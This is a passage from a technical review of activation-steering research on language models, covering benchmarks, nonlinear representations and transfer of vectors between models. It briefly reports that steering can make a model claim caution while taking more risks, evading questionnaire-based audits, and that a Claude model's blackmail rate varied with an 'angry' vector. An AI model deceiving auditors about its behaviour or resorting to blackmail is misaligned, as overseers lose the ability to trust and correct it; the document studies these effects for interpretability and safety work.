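| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

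Prompting scored much higher than the other methods, and its lead grew with model size. Its average score rose from 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the average for difference in means stayed at 0.24. The benchmark took its concepts from automatic labels for autoencoder features. These labels mostly describe particular words or narrow topics, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a method can make a model mention something. A steering vector might do better at changing a model's attitude or willingness to help.

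Later work has changed the ranking. *AxBench* had matched autoencoder features to concepts by their labels, which mostly reflect the text that activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) also measured how each feature affects the model's output, and found that most features do well on only one of the two measures. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering score. At one of the two layers tested in the 9B model, the chosen features beat every other activation-based method, and at the other they reached about 91% of the best score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It tunes the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas a prompt has no strength to tune.

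Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the observation that a prompt also works by changing activations. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

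$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$, $b$ and $z$ are trained so that the result imitates the prompt. If $w \cdot h + b$ is −1 at a token, the method leaves the activation unchanged, and if it is 2, the method adds twice the usual amount. The best versions compare favourably with prompting on the *AxBench* concepts and on persona traits. The method still uses a single direction at each layer, but its most effective version acts at every layer and adjusts the strength at every token. Plain steering may therefore give weak results more because it applies the direction equally everywhere than because of the direction itself.

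### Steering without decoding

In *AxBench*, the linear probe detects concepts about as well as the difference in means but steers less than half as well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite: a vector can steer a model even when the answer can't be decoded with the logit lens.

Nadaf built function vectors by subtracting the mean activation after incorrect worked examples from the mean activation after correct ones. He tested them on 12 tasks in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the correct token was among the ten most probable for more than 10% of the examples. Steering worked but the lens failed in 10 combinations, while the reverse happened in only three,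 all in Mistral.

This has a simpler explanation than information that is present but unreadable. At the last layer, the logit lens shows the model's actual prediction, so if the lens fails at every layer, the unsteered model mostly isn't about to give the answer. A function vector is meant to make it do so. The comparison also favours steering, because a steered answer can appear anywhere in a short generated text, while the lens checks only the next token. Nadaf also didn't train probes, which might have found the information in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode.

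Applying the output matrix to the vectors themselves produced incoherent sets of tokens, even for vectors with more than 90% steering accuracy. The vectors worked best when added at about layers 2 to 8, but the correct answer became visible only around layers 28 to 32. Both results suggest that the vector encodes something like an instruction ("give the plural"), which later layers carry out.

In Mistral, adding the vector made the answer more readable with the lens at intermediate layers, by up to 91 percentage points. In Llama and Gemma, the lens results hardly changed, even though steering worked.

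The vectors also transferred well to new wordings. In the base version of Llama, a vector for plurals was 85% accurate with the wording that produced it and 89% accurate with others, though accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation fell from 83% to 66%. Within a given task, the cosine similarity between vectors from two wordings barely predicted whether one would work on the other's prompts.

### What a model says about risk and what it does

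Steering can also change how a model describes itself without changing its decisions to match. For example, a model steered to call itself adventurous may not make bolder decisions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models from different developers, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

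The researchers measured behaviour with two games from psychology, in which a player keeps turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for a growing reward and can lose by going too far. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. They built vectors with nine methods, grouped into four families by the material each method used. For each vector, they took the difference between its effects when added and when subtracted, and divided it by the standard deviation of that difference for random directions. They counted only effects larger than 3.5 standard deviations.

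| Material used to build the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of the 40 tests of behaviour. Raising the steering strength to as much as eight times the usual level didn't change this.

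The wording of the instructions may explain some of their apparent effect on both. One instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so the resulting vector could simply steer it towards large numbers. The researchers built 12 directions for such shortcuts, covering quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, which no longer passed the threshold at any dose, while vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

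The directions that change self-reports are nearly perpendicular to those that change behaviour. Removing the components a vector shared with the other group left 92 to 102% of its effect. To test whether self-reports and behaviour could be controlled separately, the researchers combined one vector of each kind. When both vectors pointed towards risk, or both away from it, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. When the self-report vector was reversed, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases. Someone with access to a model's weights could therefore make it report caution while taking more risks, and an audit that relied on questionnaires would miss this.

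The separation may not hold for every trait. The desperation vector in Claude came from stories about characters, yet it changed the model's behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues studied one trait through single decisions, and a model's self-description might be more closely linked to its actions in longer tasks.

### Do larger models resist steering?

Some models correct off-topic answers partway through, while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in two Llama and three Gemma 2 models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked for explanations of everyday and technical subjects while steering with an unrelated autoencoder feature, at a strength where first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, they steered Llama 3.3 70B with a feature for body positions while it explained probability. It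 began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it still included a stray reference to optics.

Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of nearly 4,900 answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of them. The other four models stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Telling the 70B model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%.

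This is thin evidence for an effect of size. Only one of the five models showed much recovery, and Gemma 2 27B did not. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture or training. They also steered the 70B model at an earlier layer, about 41% of the way through compared with 48 to 62% in the others, which may have left more of the network in which to recover. They counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that returned to the subject without comment.

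Much of the recovery is probably a normal reaction to the off-topic text. When given an answer that had already gone off topic, the unsteered 70B model tried to correct itself 7 to 13.5% of the time and nearly always succeeded. The steered model tried only 2 to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases, so steering weakened its ability to recover. But the off-topic text doesn't explain all of the recovery, because the model stayed on the subject better after a natural correction than after being given an on-topic opening of the same length.

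An online post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, makes a bolder prediction from an informal test. It tried to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into calling a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at some steering strengths, while the larger ones became incoherent before they did. Two further questions, tried on the three smallest models, showed the same trend. The test used one simple vector per question and measured lost ability with five coding problems. Replies pointed out that larger models may just store facts more redundantly, and that better steering methods might still work on them. One commenter reported no clear limit for a different method in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

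Other results suggest that steering can still work in large models. The pain direction worked in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues tried task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and all seven responded reasonably well. It may be harder to make a large model deny a fact it knows well than to change its tone or willingness to help. Researchers outside the leading companies can't test this in the strongest current models because they have no access to the activations.

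### Which behaviours one vector can control

The choice of behaviour seems to matter more than the choice of model. When Tan and colleagues ranked their datasets by how well steering worked, the rankings for Llama and Qwen correlated at 0.77, although the two models differ in size, design and training data. The best-supported explanation so far is that steering works better when the example differences agree with one another, and researchers can compute this agreement before they steer.

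The model's existing abilities also matter, because a steering vector mostly redirects a model towards something it can already do. In Nadaf's experiments, accuracy without examples or steering correlated with steering success at 0.73 to 0.87. When the task was to name a broader category (such as "animal" for "dog"), steering accuracy was 90% in the base version of Gemma but 9% in the base version of Llama.

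Accurate detection is a less reliable guide to whether steering will work. Braun and colleagues found that well-separated activations predict successful steering, but the probes in *AxBench* separated concepts very well and steered badly. The two findings are compatible because Braun and colleagues compared different behaviours under one method, while *AxBench* compared different methods on the same concepts. Steering with a difference in means probably requires clean separation, but clean separation isn't enough by itself.

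The examples also need to contain the behaviour itself, as the risk study shows. Even then, the vector may control something narrower than its name suggests. The vectors built from a model's choices in one game had the largest effects in that study, but they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. They controlled how far the model went in a particular game rather than risk-taking in general. Refusal is an easier target on all these counts because tuned models already refuse many requests, the usual examples include real refusals, and the same vector works on requests about very different subjects.

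## Steering vectors and curved structures that contradict linearity

Unreliable steering vectors, which work on some questions and fail on others, don't by themselves contradict the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Hewitt (2026) reports a more direct contradiction in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that steers a language model into four different behaviours, depending only on the vector's length.

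### One vector for four tasks

The first experiment uses one vector $v$ and four coefficients, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $\alpha_i v$ steers the model towards the $i$-th task alone. One of the tasks is to write text that an AI judge rates as negative in sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Changing the coefficient changes which task the model performs, which contradicts the tenet of intensity as scaling, under which a longer vector should only make the text more negative.

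In the second experiment, two vectors each steer the model towards a different task, but their sum steers it towards a third, unrelated task. This contradicts composition as addition, which predicts that the model would do both original tasks at once.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector in small steps to make the desired responses more probable. The training objective also included a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Such penalties discourage changes that are unnecessary for the task.

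A network needs only a few thresholds to respond this way. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and later layers compute three behaviours from them.

| Added vector $(x, y)$ | A = max(0, x − y) | B = max(0, y − x) | C = max(0, x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The first vector produces A and the second produces B, but their sum produces only C. Tripling the first vector's length produces both A and C, and adding a few more thresholds could switch A off at that length.

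Suppose that on ordinary text, only one coordinate is active at a time and neither exceeds 1. The model's own activations then lie on two straight lines, A and B grow in proportion to the coordinates, and a linear probe can recover both coordinates perfectly. C appears only when an added vector takes the activation outside its usual range. A network can therefore respond very nonlinearly to added vectors even if the activations it produces by itself vary linearly.

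Vectors made in the usual way also show some nonlinearity. In Claude, blackmail peaked at a low strength of the "angry" vector and then declined. But Hewitt's vectors are much more extreme, and an optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers has a lot of freedom to find them. His experiments show that such vectors exist, but don't measure how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, but objects to treating linearity as a fact that interpretability and safety work can rely on.

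### Are optimised vectors unnatural?

One could object that these vectors are artificial, and that if the model never produces anything like them, its response to them may have little to do with how it represents concepts. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. Anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and artificial vectors should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt thinks such a definition may well exist.

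The point about performance is true but doesn't answer the objection. In *AxBench*, a trained vector steered more than twice as well as a difference in means, but training rewards a vector for its effect, whether or not the model uses anything similar. The point about averages is stronger, because if activations for different inputs are spread evenly around a circle, for example, their average is at the centre, where there may be no real activations.

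Shukla's results in *Behavior Is Not Representation* give Hewitt some support. Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts, made with four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and split each vector into features with a sparse autoencoder. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly better than chance. So none of the four methods produced vectors that clearly matched the model's own features. The autoencoder's automatic labels may be partly responsible for the poor match, as they were in *AxBench*.

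### Circles for days and months

Some of the structures that models learn on their own don't fit along one direction either. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A location, by contrast, might split into latitude and longitude.

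To read the circle, the researchers fitted a linear map $P$ from the main components of the activation $h$ to a pair of numbers. If $k$ runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday,

$$P h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Any single line has two ends, so it can't represent the week's cycle. A linear probe can still read the day if it has two outputs instead of one. The researchers describe these features as linear but not one-dimensional.

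They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on months. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so having the circles doesn't mean a model can calculate with them.

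### Steering along a curve

A straight path between two points on a circle passes through the inside. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between them is only 0.22 from the centre. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what Llama 3.1 8B does at such points. They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and compared two paths from a starting activation $h_0$ to a target $h_1$:

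$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are positions along the fitted curve, and $s$ converts a position into an activation. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order, starting from Monday. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, tokens that aren't days were sometimes more probable than any single day.

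The model's output probabilities also form a circle, because the model gives some probability to the days next to its answer. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of answers along this circle and compared it with two measures of distance between the same answers' activations.

| Correlation with distance between outputs | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
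|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The activations come from layer 28 of 32, by which point the model has probably computed most of its answer, so a close match with the outputs is not very surprising. The two paths also end at the same activation, so either works for someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". The shape of the path matters only for the intermediate steps.

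Wurgaft and colleagues also offer the kind of definition of naturalness that Hewitt asked for. They count an intervention as natural if its outputs stay close to those the model gives without it. The standard method, steering along straight lines between averages, does badly by this definition, which supports Hewitt's point about averages. But the definition doesn't clearly exclude Hewitt's vectors, because a fluent answer in a negative tone may well resemble ordinary output. The definition is also much harder to apply to open-ended text than to seven weekdays.

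### Colours, rhymes and a car on a hill

In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire collected many more examples in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. It reports that language models represent years in history along smooth curves, image models arrange colours on surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness, and a model of DNA places the whole tree of life on a complex curved surface. In a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley, the car's positions lie along a curve in activation space. Moving the activation along this curve moves the predicted car smoothly over the hill. Moving it in a straight line instead produces garbled images, or makes the car jump to another place when the line happens to cross the curve.

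A linear probe needs only one output to recover the order of positions on such a curve if the curve always advances along some direction. If the curve doubles back in every direction, as the circle does, the probe needs several outputs. Goodfire also describes a curve that runs from perfect rhymes with "-ore", such as "door", through "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 features with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", none of them about rhyme. Single directions can pick out parts of a curve like this, but a researcher who looked at them one by one would probably miss what they have in common.

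### Position stored as length

The circles and curves above are compatible with a weaker kind of linearity, because a linear probe with enough outputs can often read them. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that linear probes can't decode. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time into a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 dimensions, learned to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and to store its position as the length of the vector.

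Suppose there are two symbols, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the network scales the first, second and third by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, b becomes

$$(1, 0) + 0.1 \times (0, 1) + 0.01 \times (0, 1) = (1,\ 0.11).$$

The network reads the largest part, a, and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0.11). It then reads b, subtracts 0.1 and reads the last b. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion. A linear probe for the third symbol can't subtract the first two. The second coordinate is 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 or 1.11 in sequences that end in b, and 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1 in those that end in a. The two sets of values alternate, so no threshold separates them. The first coordinate doesn't help, because the two coordinates always add up to 1.11.

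In the real 64-dimensional networks, linear probes and more flexible ones recovered the sequence only when they removed the symbols one at a time. The researchers also tried two ways of swapping one symbol for another inside the network. They first replaced a separate linear subspace for each position, then tried adding a suitably scaled difference between the two symbols' vectors.

| Dimensions in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
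|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the repeating task | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Successful swaps, separate subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Successful swaps, scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

So the networks seem to use a separate linear subspace for each position only when they have enough dimensions. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would require about 300 directions, whereas storing position as a vector's length requires only 30.

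As in Hewitt's first experiment, the same direction means different things at different magnitudes, but here no researcher optimised the vectors to do so. The setting is still very different from a language model. The task is simple, the code works only if the network retrieves the symbols in a fixed order, and the larger networks didn't need it. Csordás and colleagues argue that superposition might put language models under similar pressure to save space, but they didn't test transformers.

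### Steering for several concepts at once

If behaviours combined by addition, a developer could steer for several at once by adding their vectors. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat with five behaviours: agreeableness, short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. Four of the vectors worked when used alone, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

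The researchers then combined the five vectors in eight ways, by summing or averaging them, with or without each vector's best coefficient, and adding or subtracting the result. Only short-sightedness still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction, and even there, both adding and subtracting the weighted sum made the model more short-sighted. For immigration, the effects were generally reversed.

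Some of this failure may come from the length of the combined vector rather than from combining behaviours. An average of five vectors contains each at a fifth of its strength, while a sum can be long enough to disrupt the model. Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as they did to individual steering, though agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. Hewitt cites Hong and colleagues (2026) for similar difficulties with several concepts, and notes that both studies offer ways to reduce them.

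Making steering vectors perpendicular doesn't stop steering for one behaviour from affecting others. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made the vectors for personality traits perpendicular, but steering for one trait still affected others, and sometimes had a weaker effect on the intended trait. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering one feature often affects many concepts even in idealised settings, and that showing two features to be in separate spaces doesn't establish that each affects only one concept.

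But prompting has a similar problem, which weakens these failures as evidence against linear representations. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, found that models struggle to follow prompts that set two concepts at once, even when the two seem independent. Part of the difficulty may therefore be writing text that satisfies both demands. Adding vectors also works in some cases. In the study of risk-taking, a vector for self-reports and a vector for behaviour usually kept their separate effects when combined.

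### Behaviours or only ordered quantities?

The circles and curves all represent things with an order or distances between them, such as dates, ages, colours and positions. Refusal has no cyclic order or spatial layout. A model can be more or less inclined to refuse, and a straight line is enough to represent that. Refusal cones and the two main axes of emotion show that behaviours can involve several dimensions, but the cones are made of straight directions, and two axes don't imply a curve. Goodfire says steering vectors would fail to control truthfulness if its geometry were complex, but doesn't show that the geometry is complex.

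Engels and colleagues looked beyond ordered quantities in their search for circles in GPT-2. They ranked 1,000 clusters of autoencoder features by how irreducible they appeared, and the clusters for days, months and years were all in the top 30. They found few other irreducible features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. Their search is therefore only weak evidence that behaviours lack such structure.

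Hewitt's experiments concern a behaviour that people commonly try to steer, but they test how the model responds to added vectors, not the shape of its own activations. The results are therefore a bigger problem for steering than for a monitor that only reads activations. A developer who has tested a vector at one strength can't assume it will have the same kind of effect at three times that strength, or in combination with another vector.

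## Mapping a direction from one model to another

The axes of two models' activation spaces don't correspond, so researchers can't copy a vector directly from one model into the other. But they can run both models on the same texts and use the resulting pairs of activations to fit a map from one space to the other.

### Fitting the map

Let $h_S(x)$ be the source model's activation for a text $x$ at a chosen layer, and $h_T(x)$ the target model's. The usual map consists of a matrix $A$ and an offset $p$ that minimise the average error:

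$$\min_{A,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert A\,h_S(x) + p - h_T(x) \rVert^2.$$

The texts can be ordinary web pages and needn't show the behaviour in question. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels:

$$(A h_1 + p) - (A h_2 + p) = A\,(h_1 - h_2).$$

A steering vector $v$ in the source model therefore becomes $Av$ in the target. Suppose both models have two dimensions and read three texts.

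| | Source activation | Target activation |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (0, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Text 2 | (1, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Text 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 0) |

The map that fits these pairs sends $(x, y)$ to $(5 - y,\ x)$, which is a quarter turn followed by a shift of (5, 0). The turn alone takes a steering vector of (3, 1) in the source to (−1, 3) in the target. Copying (3, 1) unchanged would push the target perpendicular to the correct direction. Adding the shift by mistake would give (4, 3), which is about 72 degrees off.

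Three texts are too few for the perfect fit to prove anything, so the map needs to be tested on a fourth. If that text's activation in the source model is (1, 1), the map predicts an activation of (4, 1) in the target model.

### From a small model to a larger one

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that a good linear map exists between models that share a tokeniser and training data. They suppose that such models learn the same large set of features, and that each model keeps a projection of it. If $g(x)$ stands for the full set of features, then, with simplified notation,

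$$h_S = P_S\, g + b_S, \qquad h_T = P_T\, g + b_T, \qquad A = P_T\, P_S^{+},$$

where $P_S^{+}$ undoes the source model's projection as far as possible. If the small model has dropped a feature, no linear map can restore it.

As evidence for common features, they fitted a linear map from the 16,384 autoencoder feature vectors of Gemma 2 9B to the 16,384 of Gemma 2 2B. The remaining error had a norm of about 114. This was much less than for random matrices, but it is limited evidence because unrelated feature vectors could leave a similar error. Feature vectors in such autoencoders usually have length 1, which would give the 2B vectors together a norm of 128. A regression with 3,584 predictors, one for each dimension of the 9B model, would reduce that to about 113 even if the two sets were unrelated. The random matrices may have left larger errors only because their entries were larger. The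 fit also pairs features by their position in each list, which is arbitrary in separately trained autoencoders.

The steering experiments are more convincing. Bello and colleagues fitted maps on ten million tokens of text and used them to steer the 9B model with vectors from the 2B model. Features for capital letters, dogs and French had the intended effects. For refusal, they used the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 ordinary requests. They report that the mapped vector had the same effect as the target model's own vector, whether they mapped from the small model to the large one or the reverse, but they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength.

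They also used the multiple-choice datasets of Tan and colleagues. On most tasks, the 9B model's scores when steered with the mapped vector correlated highly with its scores when steered with its own vector. But both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions, so at a steering strength of zero the correlation would be exactly 1 for any pair of vectors. A high correlation therefore doesn't measure how much of the original vector's effect survives the mapping.

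Their formula for mapping a vector adds the offset $p$, which would pull every mapped direction towards the same constant vector. The refusal vector evidently still worked. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mostly used a nonlinear map in similar experiments and, according to Bello and colleagues, had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

### German transfers, Czech doesn't

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, studied the same two Gemma models. They fitted one map from the 2B model to the 9B model and another in the opposite direction, with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other. To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activation and ran the remaining layers of the other model on the result. The average prediction loss (lower is better) was 3.28 from 2B to 9B and 2.73 from 9B to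 2B. Both were worse than either model alone, at 2.36 for the 9B model and 2.52 for the 2B model.

They then tried to change the language of the models' answers. For each of 20 European languages, the vector was the difference in means between text in that language and text in English. The 163 test prompts didn't request any particular language, and without steering, the models almost always answered in English.

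| Answers in the target language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |

The mapped vectors did far better than the 9B model's own vectors in French and Italian, but something probably went wrong with the latter. The model's own vectors reached at most 17% in ten languages and at least 24% in the other ten. The ten weak languages are consecutive when sorted by two-letter code, from Finnish (fi) to Romanian (ro). This is very unlikely to be due to the languages themselves and suggests a fault in one part of the experiment. In the other ten languages, the 9B model's own vectors averaged 58% and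 the mapped ones 20%. The 2B results don't show this pattern. Over all 20 languages, the 2B model's own vectors averaged 54% and the mapped ones 29%.

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on OpenWebText, which is overwhelmingly English and contains little Greek or Czech. The poor transfer for rarer languages may therefore be due to the maps, and the two models might still represent Greek in similar ways.

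Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. The researchers suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, near formatting tokens that the web text doesn't contain. The same problem could affect refusal vectors, which usually come from that position too. In a pair of GPT-2 models, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

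### Between model families

Models from different companies split text into different tokens, so their activations don't pair up token by token. *Atlas-Alignment* avoids this problem by recording only each feature's highest value over a whole text. It maps vectors for ten topics, such as gardening and video games, from autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B to the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The score is the increase in on-topic texts from steering, divided by the largest increase possible. If 10% of texts are on topic without steering and 46% with it, the score is 36 / 90, or 40%.

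| Layer of Llama | Own vector | Mapped by rotation | Mapped by regression | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| 12 | 49% | 38% | 4% | 3% |
| 19 | 51% | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| 25 | 34% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| 30 | 38% | 38% | 7% | 3% |

The best method, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. Its vectors trail Llama's own by 5.6 points on average across layers, but by 14 points at layer 19, where Llama's own vectors work best. Vectors mapped by plain regression barely beat random ones. In a related test of whether mapping could identify the right feature in Llama, regression scored 0.85 out of 1 with 10,000 texts but 0.03 with 500,000. More data shouldn't make a sound fit this much worse, so the failure probably comes from how the study computes or uses the regression. The failure is therefore weak evidence against linear maps in general, especially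 since the Gemma experiments also used regression.

All of these methods pair each target layer with a single source layer. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead build each target layer from a weighted mixture of source layers, with weights that depend on the text. A matrix and a small nonlinear network then convert the mixture into the target's space. They tested all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

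Mapped activations were closest to the target model's real activation for the same prompt in 81 to 85% of test cases, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 69 to 76% when layers were paired by relative depth. The improvement was largest between models from different families. Limiting each target layer to one source layer made the results worse, so some failed transfers may be due to the choice of layers. The benefit was smaller on a practical task, where a probe for wrong answers to trivia questions reached an AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 after mapping, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were paired by depth.

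### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a general reason to expect such maps to work. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their most striking evidence is that a language model's representations of captions and an image model's representations of the matching pictures are more alike when the models are more capable.

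One way to measure this is to find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each caption in the language model and of each picture in the image model. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours for item $i$, the score is their average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

With 1,024 items and $k = 10$, unrelated models would score about 1%. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

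Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher by chance. CKA rises with the number of dimensions even for unrelated activations. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and recalculated the best match many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

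$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

They repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

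*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the items into the shortest possible network, then counts the links that two models share. After correction, this score also rose with capability and correlated at 0.97 with neighbour overlap. Part of that correlation is built in, because the shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour.

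Requiring distances to agree lowered the scores much more. When a shared link lost about 60% of its weight for a 10% difference in distance, 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained. When a 1% difference caused the same loss, about 6% of each score remained. The increase with capability also weakened as the requirement became stricter.

These results don't settle whether a steering vector can transfer. A linear map can stretch a space, so distances may differ between two models even when an exact linear map connects them. Nearest neighbours may also match when only a nonlinear map connects the models. The experiments compare language models with image models, while steering vectors are transferred between language models.

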